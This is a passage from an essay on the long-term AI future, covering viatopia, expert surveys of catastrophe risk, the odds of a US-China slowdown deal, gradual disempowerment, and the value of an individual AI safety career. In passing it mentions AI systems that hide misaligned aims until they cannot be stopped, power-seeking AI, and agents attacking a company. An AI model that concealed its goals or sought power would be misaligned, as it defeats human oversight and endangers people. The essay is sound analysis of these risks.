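Even a few such threats could ruin an otherwise excellent future. In the earlier example with separate scores, a thousand star systems of misery would bring the total down to about zero, however many happy ones there were. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't studied threats in much depth, and that researchers publish little about them for fear of giving people ideas. So it is hard to know how optimistic to be about trade.

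MacAskill once thought F was below 1%. He raised his estimate to nearly 10% after hearing some of these arguments, then lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%, after studying them more closely. These figures summarize his views, but nobody has a way to check them.

### Would markets get there?

Perhaps we could reach a near-best future without anyone aiming at the good. Adam Smith observed that butchers and bakers provide our dinner out of self-interest, and people pursuing their own wealth have made the world much richer. A commenter called Simon suggested that markets could still work this way after superintelligence, as long as governments prevent monopolies and tax harmful side effects. He based this on two economic theorems, which he took to show that markets without such failures maximise social welfare.

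Toby Ord, a philosopher who has worked with MacAskill, replied that the theorems don't show this. The first theorem is that under ideal conditions a market reaches an outcome where nobody can gain without someone else losing. In that outcome, one person could still have everything while eight billion are miserable, since helping them would leave the rich person with less. The second is that a market can reach the best outcome if the government first redistributes wealth, perhaps massively. Simon agreed that redistribution was essential and said he meant that existing institutions might be enough to do it.

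That is a reasonable starting point for people alive at the time. But it leaves out anyone with nothing to spend, including animals, people who don't exist yet, and digital minds owned by someone else. A company might profit by creating digital workers whose lives are bad. Governments could pass laws to prevent this, but someone would first have to care enough to demand them.

### Viatopia as a practical answer

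If we don't know what the best future looks like and won't get there by default, it is hard to know what to aim for. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes aiming for a society that can work out what the best future is. He compares this to a teenager who doesn't know what career she wants getting a good education, which will help her in almost any career.

In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. He suggests that such a society would be rich, scientifically advanced, good at avoiding war and very unlikely to suffer a catastrophe. It would also keep many possible futures open, encourage people to reflect on their values, and make decisions in a way that lets better arguments win.

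Unlike a fixed utopia, viatopia doesn't specify the destination. MacAskill notes that many of the ideal societies philosophers have designed since Plato now look horrible, and he expects any we designed would look just as bad to our descendants.

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper gave further reasons to distrust such designs. He argued that rebuilding a whole society from a blueprint takes a small group of very powerful people, who will find it hard to listen to complaints. They also change so much at once that they can't tell which change caused which result, so they can't learn from their mistakes. And since reason alone can't settle which ideal is right, they are likely to use force against people who prefer a different one. Popper recommended "piecemeal engineering", in which reformers tackle the worst problems one at a time and see what works.

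The futurist Kevin Kelly calls a similar approach "protopianism". MacAskill sees a lot of merit in it but doesn't think it is enough for the arrival of superintelligence, when many huge problems will come at once and people will have to choose between them. They can't use protopianism to work out whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to make better decisions.

This seems right, but viatopia doesn't fully escape Popper's criticism. MacAskill wants its institutions to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. If they turned out to have a serious flaw, it would be harder to fix.

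David Mathers, another commenter, asked why people who are bad at describing utopia would be better at describing viatopia. The example of the teenager partly answers him, because people can agree that peace and education are useful while disagreeing about what they are for. Wei Dai's deeper objection is that people strongly disagree about which arguments are better, so they may not be able to tell whether the better ones are winning. A reader of Forethought's newsletter doubted that humanity could have a productive discussion about where to go, and called the hope of consensus a kind of utopianism.

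MacAskill and Moorhouse compare pursuing eutopia to sailing towards a distant island. In the April discussion, one participant preferred the image of improving the ship. The participant argued that humanity will probably miss the island, so it should aim for somewhere very good that is easier to reach. This is a strong objection to chasing a particular ideal, but viatopia is itself largely a plan for improving the ship. The two approaches differ if the easier place turns out to be hard to leave, because MacAskill would want people to keep looking, while the participant might be happy to stay.

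### The cost of keeping options open

Looking further has drawbacks. While a society reflects, people may go without things they would have enjoyed, and some may die of diseases it could have cured. Delay also keeps bad options open as well as good ones, which might benefit a future dictator. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves warn that a society too worried about moral mistakes could become meddling and paranoid.

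MacAskill replies that the reflection need not take long, because superintelligent AI might fit the equivalent of centuries of debate into a few years. But people would still need time to understand the conclusions and decide whether they trust them.

One participant in the April discussion wanted to pause AI development immediately, so that people could work on these questions before AI made some of the choices for them. Another preferred an international pause in two years, when more capable AI could help with the research and might make the pause ten times as useful. But the second participant worried that arguing about the date could make any pause less likely, and supported efforts to prepare for one now.

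## How likely a good outcome is, and what that says about leverage

MacAskill puts the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century above 80%, but that is one person's judgement. Surveys of AI researchers give similar averages, though the researchers disagree so much that few of their estimates are close to the average.

### What AI researchers expect

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The first survey asked them to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to estimate how likely the long-run effect on humanity was to be good or bad. The median probabilities were 20% for "extremely good" and 5% for "extremely bad", a category that included human extinction as an example.

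In October 2023, 2,778 researchers answered the third round of the survey. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 68.3% of them thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Still, 48% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 59% of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

AI Impacts also asks how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. In 2023, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2% (Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

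AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers published in six leading journals and conferences. About 10% replied. The median estimate of extinction or disempowerment was now 10% and the mean 18.3%. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the political writer Richard Hanania notes that a quarter of respondents said 1% or less and another quarter said 25% or more.

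The median doubled, but the mean rose by only two points. The doubling may exaggerate the change, because people like round numbers, and a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their minds.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 round. He argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions assume a danger of extinction. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, thinks critics underestimate its methods, and wrote AI Impacts' *FAQ* to answer them. Her team also found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. This makes bias by age or country less likely, but people who share Dietterich's view may still have ignored the invitation.

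Survey answers depend on how the question is worded. In the latest round, the researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, they said 2098. If a change of wording can move a date by 56 years, the difference between a 5% and a 10% estimate of the risk of disaster doesn't mean much.

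The researchers also answered before AI was doing much of the work inside AI companies, and the survey probably includes too few people from those companies because they publish less than they used to. Some insiders are more worried. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the risk of extinction at 10% or more. Palisade Research, a non-profit that warns about AI, interviewed both for a series and acknowledges that its sample is not representative.

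A newspaper survey of 50 Nordic researchers shows the same spread. In Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 60–80%, others call the evidence for such a risk very weak, and a third group thinks nobody knows enough to give a number.

Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10%, and the answers varied much less than people's. He thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including the results of these surveys, so asking them doesn't settle the matter.

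### How many people expect AI to do good

Four other polls asked whether AI would be beneficial on the whole. The Pew Research Center ran one (reported by Portfolio), University College London ran another (Tech Brew, 2025), and the news site Cybernews ran a third (Alliancy, *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*). *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) reports the fourth and compares its results with Pew's.

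| Who was asked | Year | What they expected | Share who expected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts (Pew) | 2025 | A positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% |
| American adults (Pew) | 2025 | The same | 17% |
| People who work with AI (*Do as I Say, Not as You Do*) | 2026 | A favourable long-term impact | 33% |
| The public (*Do as I Say, Not as You Do*) | 2026 | The same | 10% |
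| Over 4,200 AI researchers (University College London) | 2024 | More benefits than risks | 54% |
| 103 AI researchers (Cybernews) | 2026 | A positive effect on humanity | Nearly half |

The experts are consistently more hopeful than the public. But these figures are shares of people, so if half of researchers expect AI to do good, that doesn't mean there is a 50% chance that it will. Many people are also both hopeful and worried. In the Cybernews poll, over four in ten researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or more.

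Subtracting the risk of disaster from 100% doesn't give the chance of a good outcome. A commenter on Hanania's essay pointed out that in many of the futures where people survive, AI never becomes superhuman. Those futures would avoid catastrophe but might not bring a cure for cancer.

### The odds for Plan A

Kokotajlo and his co-authors propose Plan A, the deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence. They give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but thinks every alternative is worse.

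If Plan A has a 5% chance of happening and an 85% chance of avoiding catastrophe when it does, the chance that it happens and avoids catastrophe is about 4%. With a 20% chance of happening, that figure rises to 17%. The chance of a good outcome through Plan A is probably a little lower, because the benefits must also reach most people.

Kokotajlo soon became more hopeful. On 3 August, the host of a Lawfare podcast said that Kokotajlo had raised his estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18% after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He had also lowered his estimate for Plan D, in which companies race as fast as they can, from 30% to 20%. At 18%, the chance that Plan A happens and avoids catastrophe is about 15%. Accounts of the original odds differ, though. Timewell gives them as 3–15% for Plan A and 25–50% for Plan D.

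The August figure may already be too high. Kokotajlo then thought AI companies would probably not automate their own research before the end of 2027. But by November he wrote that the intelligence explosion seemed likely to happen in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). A report from METR had just concluded that AI progress at Anthropic was, very roughly, twice as fast as in previous years. Anthropic withheld the most important data, so outsiders can't check this. But if Kokotajlo is right about 2027, the scenario's 2029 deal would come too late.

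None of these figures is the total chance of a good outcome, because AI could also go well without Plan A. Alignment might turn out to be easy, a shorter slowdown might be enough, or AI might improve slowly for technical reasons. The total is

P(good) = P(Plan A) × P(good if Plan A) + P(no Plan A) × P(good if no Plan A).

If we use Kokotajlo's 18% for the chance that Plan A is adopted, and treat his 85% as the chance that things go well under it, the total chance of a good outcome depends on how likely one is without the plan. If that likelihood is 10%, the total is about 23%. If it is 30%, the total is 40%, and most of that comes from futures in which nobody adopts the plan. Kokotajlo would presumably choose a low number, since he thinks AIs are more likely than not to turn on us under current conditions.

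The same formula shows how much it would help to make Plan A more likely. If the chance of a good outcome is 30% without the plan and 85% with it, each extra percentage point for Plan A raises the overall chance of a good outcome by 0.55 points. If the chance without the plan is 80%, each point adds only 0.05. So the case for working on Plan A depends less on how likely the plan is than on how much it would improve the chance of a good outcome.

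### Many things have to go right

A common reason for pessimism is that a good outcome has many conditions. Suppose there are five:

- governments and companies allow enough time for safety work
- researchers solve alignment
- nobody uses AI to seize power
- nobody uses it to start a ruinous war or pandemic
- the benefits reach most people.

If the five conditions are independent and each has a 70% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so at least one will probably fail.

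However, the conditions are unlikely to be independent. Competent governments would be better at buying time, preventing coups and sharing the benefits. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run, and each condition has a 95% chance of holding in a well-run world and a 45% chance in a badly run one. Each condition still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance that all five hold is now (0.95⁵ + 0.45⁵)/2, or about 40%. If the conditions always held or failed together, it would be 70%.

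This happens because each condition that holds is evidence that the world is well run. Once four have held, the chance that the fifth will hold rises from 70% to 93%. Multiplying the five chances as if they were independent therefore underestimates the chance that all five hold.

But some conditions conflict. Plan B's single American project, for example, might allow more time for safety research, but it would also make it easier to seize power. Conflicts like this can push the chance of meeting all five conditions below 17%.

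A good outcome can also happen in more than one way. If two independent routes each have a 17% chance, the chance that at least one works is 31%. The real chance would be lower, because nearly every route to superintelligence depends on alignment, so both would often fail together.

People can also correct some mistakes. If they repaired half of all failures, each condition's chance would rise from 70% to 85%, and the chance that all five hold would rise to 44%, even if the conditions were independent. Repair is realistic for a bad tax law, which a later government can change, but much less realistic for a misaligned AI that hides its aims until nobody can stop it.

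The argument from many conditions can equally be used to suggest that catastrophe is unlikely. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) lists six conditions for a catastrophe caused by power-seeking AI before 2070 and multiplies their probabilities to get about 5%, though Carlsmith later raised his estimate to over 10%. A long list of conditions makes any outcome look unlikely, so it matters whether the outcome could still happen if one of them fails. For instance, a good outcome may still be possible if researchers haven't solved alignment but governments can keep AI development paused.

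### Whether there is enough time to solve alignment

All things considered, Kokotajlo thinks people will not solve alignment in time. He expects that companies would need to stop several times on the way to superintelligence to work out what had gone wrong and perhaps retrain some systems. Each stop might take only a few months, but they would add up. Just as seat belts and airbags add to the cost of a car, he says, making AI safe will take time, and he doubts that a company going at full speed can spare any.

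He is particularly worried about letting each generation of AI align the next. In the Lawfare interview, he imagines putting Claude in charge of Anthropic and having it build the next Claude, which builds the one after that, faster and faster. People would have to trust every step, and he doesn't think today's systems are aligned well enough to take the first one.

However, a mostly aligned AI might notice and fix faults in its successor, so that errors shrink instead of growing. Nobody knows which would happen. Kokotajlo is pessimistic largely because of the schedule, which governments and companies can change. He thinks Plan A would probably allow enough time if people carried it out really well. Someone who thinks alignment is too hard to solve even in several decades has less reason to be encouraged by a delay.

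### What happens when nobody needs people's work

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their future even if no AI rebels and nobody stages a coup.

The argument starts from the fact that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and cultures need people to create them and pass them on. If AI can do all of this more cheaply, institutions that keep relying on people will tend to lose out to those that don't. Each replacement may be sensible on its own, but together they remove institutions' reasons to pay attention to what people want.

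The changes also reinforce each other. Companies that earn most of their money from AI could lobby for laws that suit them, and governments that get most of their taxes from those companies would have good reason to pass them. AI-made news and entertainment could persuade voters to accept this. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues think people might eventually be unable to reverse the process, which would make it an existential catastrophe.

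Most pensioners have stopped working but still have incomes and a great deal of political influence. They are protected because their societies depend on workers, who include their children and who expect to retire themselves. That protection would disappear if nobody's work were needed.

A better reply is that people still have votes, property and jobs to bargain with. They could use these to win a guaranteed share of the income from AI, like Plan A's dividend. Another idea is to give everyone permanent control over some AI of their own, so that they always have something to withhold.

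In the Council on Foreign Relations article *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, almost all of the foreign policy experts agreed that governments are failing to keep pace with AI and that AI companies are already gaining power at governments' expense. If gradual disempowerment is a real danger, though, people have a reason to act early, because they will have less to bargain with later.

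### How much effort can change the odds

Someone who accepts all these reasons for doubt might conclude that a good outcome has only a 10% chance. Whether she should give up depends on how far effort could change that figure.

One way to estimate this uses odds. If the probability of a good outcome is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), so 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. If effort raises the log-odds by a small fixed amount d, the probability rises by about

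p(1 − p) × d.

For example, a shift of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 1.105. If the chance of success starts at 50%, the odds go from 1 to 1.105 and the chance rises to 52.5%.

| Chance of a good outcome | Gain from a shift of 0.1 in the log-odds |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 points |
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 50% | 2.5 points |
| 90% | 0.9 points |
| 99% | 0.1 points |

Effort makes the most difference when the chance of a good outcome is about 50%, which is Irving's estimate. When the chance is 10%, effort makes over a third as much difference, the same as when it is 90%. So someone who thinks disaster is 90% likely and someone who thinks success is 90% likely should agree about how much the work would help.

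If the chance of a good outcome is 1%, raising the log-odds by 0.1 adds only about 0.1 percentage points, a twenty-fifth of what it adds at 50%. But if the alternative is the death of eight billion people, that still saves about eight million lives on average. A shift of this size would probably take many people, so one person should not expect to achieve it alone.

The fixed shift is an assumption, and whether it is reasonable depends on why someone is pessimistic. If they are pessimistic because they think alignment is extraordinarily hard, the same effort may shift the log-odds by much less than 0.1. If they are pessimistic because hardly anyone is working on the problem, the first serious effort might shift the log-odds by much more.

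The calculation also changes if she doesn't know what the chance is. Suppose she thinks alignment is either so easy that a good outcome has a 99% chance, or so hard that it has a 1% chance, and she finds these equally likely. Her overall estimate is 50%, but a shift of 0.1 would add only 0.1 points in either case, not 2.5. Because expert opinion is so divided, an average estimate near the middle could mean that the outcome could easily go either way, or that it is nearly settled and nobody knows which way.

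Some evidence suggests that experts don't think the outcome is settled. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 AI experts about 24 risks over the next five years. The experts judged that 18 of these risks had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if people carried on as usual. With practical safety measures, the number fell to five, including weapons and cyberattacks, unemployment and inequality, and concentration of power. The effect of the measures is the experts' opinion rather than an observed result, and a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe. The experts also placed most of the responsibility on AI developers and governments, not on ordinary people.

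One commenter on Hanania's essay suggested that some people estimate a low risk of disaster because they expect governments to restrain AI. Those forecasts would be wrong if voters and officials took them as a sign that nothing needed doing.

### Planning for the futures where effort helps

Yudkowsky made a similar point in his essay "Death with Dignity", published on April Fools' Day 2022, though he was deliberately unclear about how serious it was. He describes humanity's chance of surviving AI as close to zero and suggests that people aim for a more dignified death instead. He measures dignity in log-odds, so anyone who doubles the odds of survival earns one "bit" of it, however low the odds were.

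This gives people who have lost hope something they can still achieve, but a bit of dignity isn't always worth the same amount. Doubling even odds raises the chance of survival from 50% to 67%, while doubling odds of 1 to 999 raises it from 0.1% to 0.2%. Both earn one bit, but the first saves over 160 times as many lives on average. Percentage points are therefore a better measure than bits for someone deciding where to give money.

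Jeffrey Ladish, who used to work at Anthropic, worried that talk of dying with dignity would encourage people to give up. The title of his 2022 post, "Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs", borrows a phrase from card games, where a losing player works out which cards could still win the game and plays as if one of them will turn up. Engineers could do the same before any treaty exists by developing devices to inspect data centres. Much of this work will be wasted if governments never agree on a treaty, but the devices will be ready if governments suddenly become willing.

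As with the knee exercises, the cost of building the devices counts even in the futures where they achieve nothing.

People can easily take this advice too far. In his essay, Yudkowsky warns against letting the fact that everyone will die if a doomed scheme fails become a reason to pretend it will work. He thinks people who do this are no longer dealing with the real world, but with a more comfortable imaginary one.

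Each convenient assumption a plan relies on reduces the share of futures in which it can help, and a few together can reduce that share to almost nothing. Suppose a research programme would help only if alignment is easy, China accepts inspections and every major company cooperates. If each of these has a 20% chance and they are independent, all three will happen in only 0.8% of futures. Even if the programme raised the chance of a good outcome by 5 percentage points in those futures, it would add just 0.04 points overall. A programme that adds only 0.2 points, but does so in 60% of futures, would add 0.12 points overall, three times as much.

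Ignoring inconvenient futures can also make them worse. A company that plans only for alignment being easy might decide to build superintelligence as fast as possible. If alignment turned out to be hard, the company would have used up the time researchers needed to solve it.

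## What one person's contribution is worth among many

Changing the odds of a good AI outcome even slightly would probably take many people. Any one of them could decline to help, saying that the outcome will be the same whatever she does.

Someone who doubts that her work matters for how AI turns out might mean that her effort is too small to matter, like one more vote, that other causes have already settled the outcome, or that someone else will do the work if she doesn't. Answering one of these objections may not answer the others. For example, a surgeon's operation has a large effect, but if a colleague was free to do it equally well, the patient would have lived anyway.

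### Why small chances count

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), that it is a mistake to ignore a chance or an effect just because it is tiny. Engineers who design nuclear reactors can't ignore a one-in-a-million chance that a component will fail disastrously on a given day, because with a million such components they should expect about one failure a day.

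Shelly Kagan applied this to shopping in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). In his example, a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases don't affect his orders, but one in 25 makes him order another crate. A customer therefore has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer, which is one chicken on average. The size of the crate doesn't matter, because if it holds T chickens, the expected effect is 1/T × T = 1.

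The butcher's order depends on the day's total, so a customer's place in the queue doesn't matter. If 67 people buy a chicken, the butcher orders two crates, as he would have for 66, so no single customer changed the order. If exactly 75 people buy one, any of them could have prevented the third crate by staying away. Customers don't know the total when they decide, so the right estimate of each one's chance of changing the order is 1 in 25. Similarly, if a law on AI passes by 20 votes, no single legislator's vote was decisive, but that doesn't mean they were wrong to turn up.

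Kagan allows an exception for people with special information. If a customer knew for certain that exactly 66 other people would buy a chicken that day, he would know that his own purchase changed nothing.

### When buffers absorb the effect

In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) replies that people often do have such information. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. One customer could in principle trigger 5,000 extra shirts, but anyone who knows Richard's sales knows this almost certainly won't happen.

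Suppose that monthly sales follow a bell curve with an average of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 500. The chance that one extra order is decisive is then about 1 in 80 billion. Multiplying that chance by 5,000 shirts gives an expected effect of about 0.00000006 of a shirt, rather than one shirt.

Budolfson thinks real markets have similar buffers. Some meat at supermarkets and wholesalers always goes out of date and ends up as dog food, so this surplus can absorb a small change in demand before it reaches a farm. Even a small buffer can have this effect if it is reliable.

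Richard Yetter Chappell replies in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) that arguments like this tend to count against the group's effort as well as the individual's. If 500 friends all ordered a shirt, expected sales would be only 15,500, and the shirt seller would almost certainly print no more than usual. So what one friend has reason to do does not conflict here with what they all have reason to do.

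How much one person's contribution adds depends on how many other people contribute. If 3,000 new customers order shirts in the same month, expected sales rise to 18,000, and one more order then adds about four shirts on average. An order can add almost nothing or several times the average, depending on how close other people's orders bring the total to the threshold.

AI companies and governments have buffers too. A legislator may ignore the first hundred letters about AI, and one worried engineer may be unable to change a company's launch date. But Budolfson's argument applies only when people reliably know that the threshold is far away. Richard's customers know this, whereas AI researchers can't agree whether the risk of disaster is 1% or 25%. That uncertainty makes it hard to be confident that one person's effect is close to zero, though it doesn't prove that the effect equals the average.

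### The chance of deciding an election

Voting is a useful test because researchers can estimate the chance that one vote decides the result. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated this for the 2008 US presidential election using forecasts from the week before. For each state, they multiplied the chance that its electoral votes would be needed to win the electoral college by the chance that, in that case, the state's popular vote would be tied. The average voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election, while voters in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado had about a 1 in 10 million chance.

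Suppose the better candidate's victory would be worth $100 to each of 300 million Americans, or $30 billion in total. A vote with a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election is then worth $500 on average, and a vote in Colorado, where the chance is 1 in 10 million, is worth $3,000. The voter's own expected gain is far less than a cent, so she has a good reason to spend an hour voting only if she cares about other people.

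Toby Ord gives a more general argument in *A new argument for estimating the probability* (2024). He shows that in a single-level election, one without an electoral college, one vote's chance of being decisive can't be much lower than one in the number of voters unless the result is a foregone conclusion. His proof assumes that the forecast of the vote share has only one peak.

The forecast of the vote share normally peaks on the favourite's side of 50%, so its height can only fall from 50% into the range where the underdog wins. Its height at 50% is therefore at least its average height over that range. With n voters and an underdog whose probability of winning is q, the chance that one vote is decisive is at least about 2q/n. For a million voters and an underdog with a 10% chance, this lower bound is 1 in 5 million.

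Budolfson compares his buffers to models of voting in which the chance that one vote decides the election falls close to zero once a candidate has a reliable lead. Ord thinks models that give this result are mistaken. Budolfson accepts that voters may know too little about the size of the lead for the models to apply, but he thinks markets are more predictable.

Ord's argument may not apply to AI. If someone thinks alignment is either very easy or nearly impossible, their forecast has two peaks with a dip between them, and one person's chance of being decisive could then be far lower.

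### Helping without making a difference

Some contributions seem too small to have any chance of tipping the outcome. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky, 2023) discusses an example of Parfit's in which 10,000 men in a desert are in pain from thirst. Another 10,000 people each have a pint of water they could pour into a cart, whose contents will be divided equally among the men. One pint gives each man about one extra drop, and he can't feel the difference. But if everyone keeps their pint for that reason, the men get nothing.

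Kagan denies that every step can be imperceptible in a case like this. He imagines a torture machine with a thousand switches, each of which supposedly raises the current too little for the victim to notice. If the victim's answer to "are you in pain?" never changed from one switch to the next, he would still say no with all thousand switched on. So at least one switch must make a difference he can feel, and anyone who flips a switch risks flipping that one.

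*Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* raises the possibility that some harms have no sharp threshold. If so, there may be no fact about whether one extra contribution played any part.

Julia Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues that a person can help bring something about without making a difference to whether it happens. But not every contribution helps, because some are superfluous.

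One of her examples is a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. To feed some starving hikers, one person puts in $5 and another puts in $10, enough for three bars. A third person's quarter wouldn't buy another bar, so it wouldn't help. Adding a pint of water to the cart does help as long as the men might otherwise stay thirsty because too few people gave water. If a machine were certain to fill the cart anyway, the pint wouldn't help either.

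On this view, people can help to bring about a good AI outcome even if none of them will be decisive, but only while the outcome still depends on what they do. If it were already certain or impossible, nobody could help.

Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, argues that the helping account fails as a general solution by Nefsky's own standards. The account also leaves open how much a contribution is worth. Suppose one of the people with a pint is standing next to another thirsty man, who could drink all of it and feel much better. She should surely give it to him instead of adding a drop to each of 10,000 drinks. Both choices would help, so to explain why she should, we have to compare how much good each would do.

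### A one-in-a-million share of a good AI outcome

Suppose 20,000 people work on making AI go well, and together they raise the chance of a good outcome by 2 percentage points. The average share is 0.02/20,000, or one in a million. If the alternative is the death of all 8 billion people, that share is equivalent in expectation to saving 8,000 lives.

The worker herself gains very little. If she would otherwise have 40 more years to live, a one-in-a-million better chance of surviving adds about 21 minutes to her life expectancy. So even if a career in AI safety has a lot of influence, it would be a poor way for her to protect herself.

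The average share can also be a bad guide to what one person adds. Kagan gives Parfit's example of five people who save 25 lives when four could have done it. Each person's share is five lives. But if one of them could have left and saved a single stranger instead, she should have done so, because the other four would still have saved all 25.

**Diminishing returns.** The first people in a field usually take on the most promising work, so later ones add less. A commenter on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety under different opinions*, a 2022 post by Jordan Taylor, made this point about an estimate that divided the field's total effect by the number of people in it. The commenter thought that cutting the number of researchers from 1,000 to 500 would reduce the chance of preventing disaster by much less than half.

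If the total effect of n people is proportional to ln n, the natural logarithm of n, the last person to join adds about 1/ln n of the average share. For 20,000 people, ln n is about 9.9, so the last person adds about a tenth of the average, or 800 lives.

**Replaceability.** If she turns the job down, the employer may hire someone else. Venkatesh's *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* treats this as a separate problem from tiny effects, and the surgeon's case shows why. If there is a 70% chance that someone equally good would have done the same work, the surgeon's expected contribution falls from 800 lives to 240.

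That discount may be too large, because her taking the job frees the other candidate to do different work that may also be useful. It may instead be too small if there are so many good applicants that one of them would almost certainly have filled the job.

The 2-point figure for the field's total effect is a guess. If the true figure is 0.2 points, the estimate falls from 240 lives to 24, and if the field achieves nothing, it falls to zero.

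| Assumption added | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| Average share of 2 points | 8,000 |
| Returns diminish logarithmically | 800 |
| 70% chance of an equally good replacement | 240 |
| The field adds 0.2 points instead of 2 | 24 |

Saving 24 lives is still a lot for one career, but it might no longer be the best use of that career. According to *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026), the charity evaluator GiveWell recommends charities that save a life for roughly $4,000. At that price, saving 24 lives would cost about $96,000, which many well-paid people could give away over a career. Saving the original 8,000 would cost about $32 million.

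Other adjustments can raise the estimate of her contribution. She may be much better than anyone who would replace her. A political campaign may have increasing returns because nobody notices it until it reaches a certain size. The field as a whole may also achieve more than 2 points.

The 2-point figure already includes the possibility that the outcome is settled, so subtracting more for that possibility would count it twice. For example, if there is a 90% chance that the outcome is settled, and the field adds 20 percentage points in the remaining 10% of cases, the average gain is 2 points.

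### Published estimates for AI safety workers

By 2023, some people interested in AI safety were measuring its value in "microdooms", each a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. Simple models from that time start with a field of 350 people. One assumes that 100,000 people would cut the risk by 20 percentage points in total, with logarithmic returns, so one more person averts 49 microdooms. Another assumes that growing to 10,000 people would cut the risk by 10 points at a steady rate, so each added person averts 10 microdooms.

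In April 2026, Hazem, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, tried to make a cautious estimate of how much good a new researcher does. He assumed a field of about 1,100 people, in which each doubling of total research effort cuts the risk by 5% of its current level. He also assumed that 70% of a new researcher's work would have happened without her. With a 0.75% risk of catastrophe, he concluded that she does as much good as someone who gives about $5 million a year to GiveWell's charities. Much of this comes from counting future generations, which brings the number of people at stake to about 90 billion.

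In May, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety pointed out that the group had never given the 0.75% figure Hazem attributed to it. Its estimate in 2022 was 25%, and using that instead would raise the calculated risk reduction 33-fold. Hazem had used an AI model to find sources and could no longer say where the 0.75% came from. He left the calculation unchanged, warned that other numbers were probably wrong too, and said he now endorsed it only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

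His other inputs are uncertain too. The 5% comes from a forum comment that suggested 5–10%, and he says nobody has measured it. His 30% is a guess. He thinks new researchers aren't fully replaceable, and cites figures from the training programme MATS, where applications grow 1.8-fold a year while the number of working researchers grows only 1.25-fold. But those figures might equally mean that more people are competing for each job, which would make each person easier to replace.

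*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, also from April 2026, gives a low estimate and a best guess of each researcher's contribution in years of human life. The low estimate is 830 years, which assumes that 10,000 researchers have a 1% chance of reducing the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point. The best guess is 5 million years, about 6,000 times as much, and assumes that 2,500 researchers have a 50% chance of reducing the risk by 5 points.

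These estimates are easier to compare in microdooms.

| Estimate | Microdooms averted per worker |
|---|---|
| 2023 model with logarithmic returns | 49 |
| 2023 model with steady returns | 10 |
| Hazem, as published | A few hundredths |
| Hazem, with a 25% risk | About 1 |
| *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, low estimate | 0.01 |
| *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, best guess | 10 |

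The highest estimate is nearly 5,000 times the lowest, mainly because they are based on different guesses about how much the whole field achieves. The estimates also assume that the work does some good, and Yudkowsky commented on Hazem's post that ensuring this is the hard part. They are most useful for showing which assumptions matter, and an estimate of 10 instead of 1 is not a good reason to choose a career.

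### Tiny chances of enormous value

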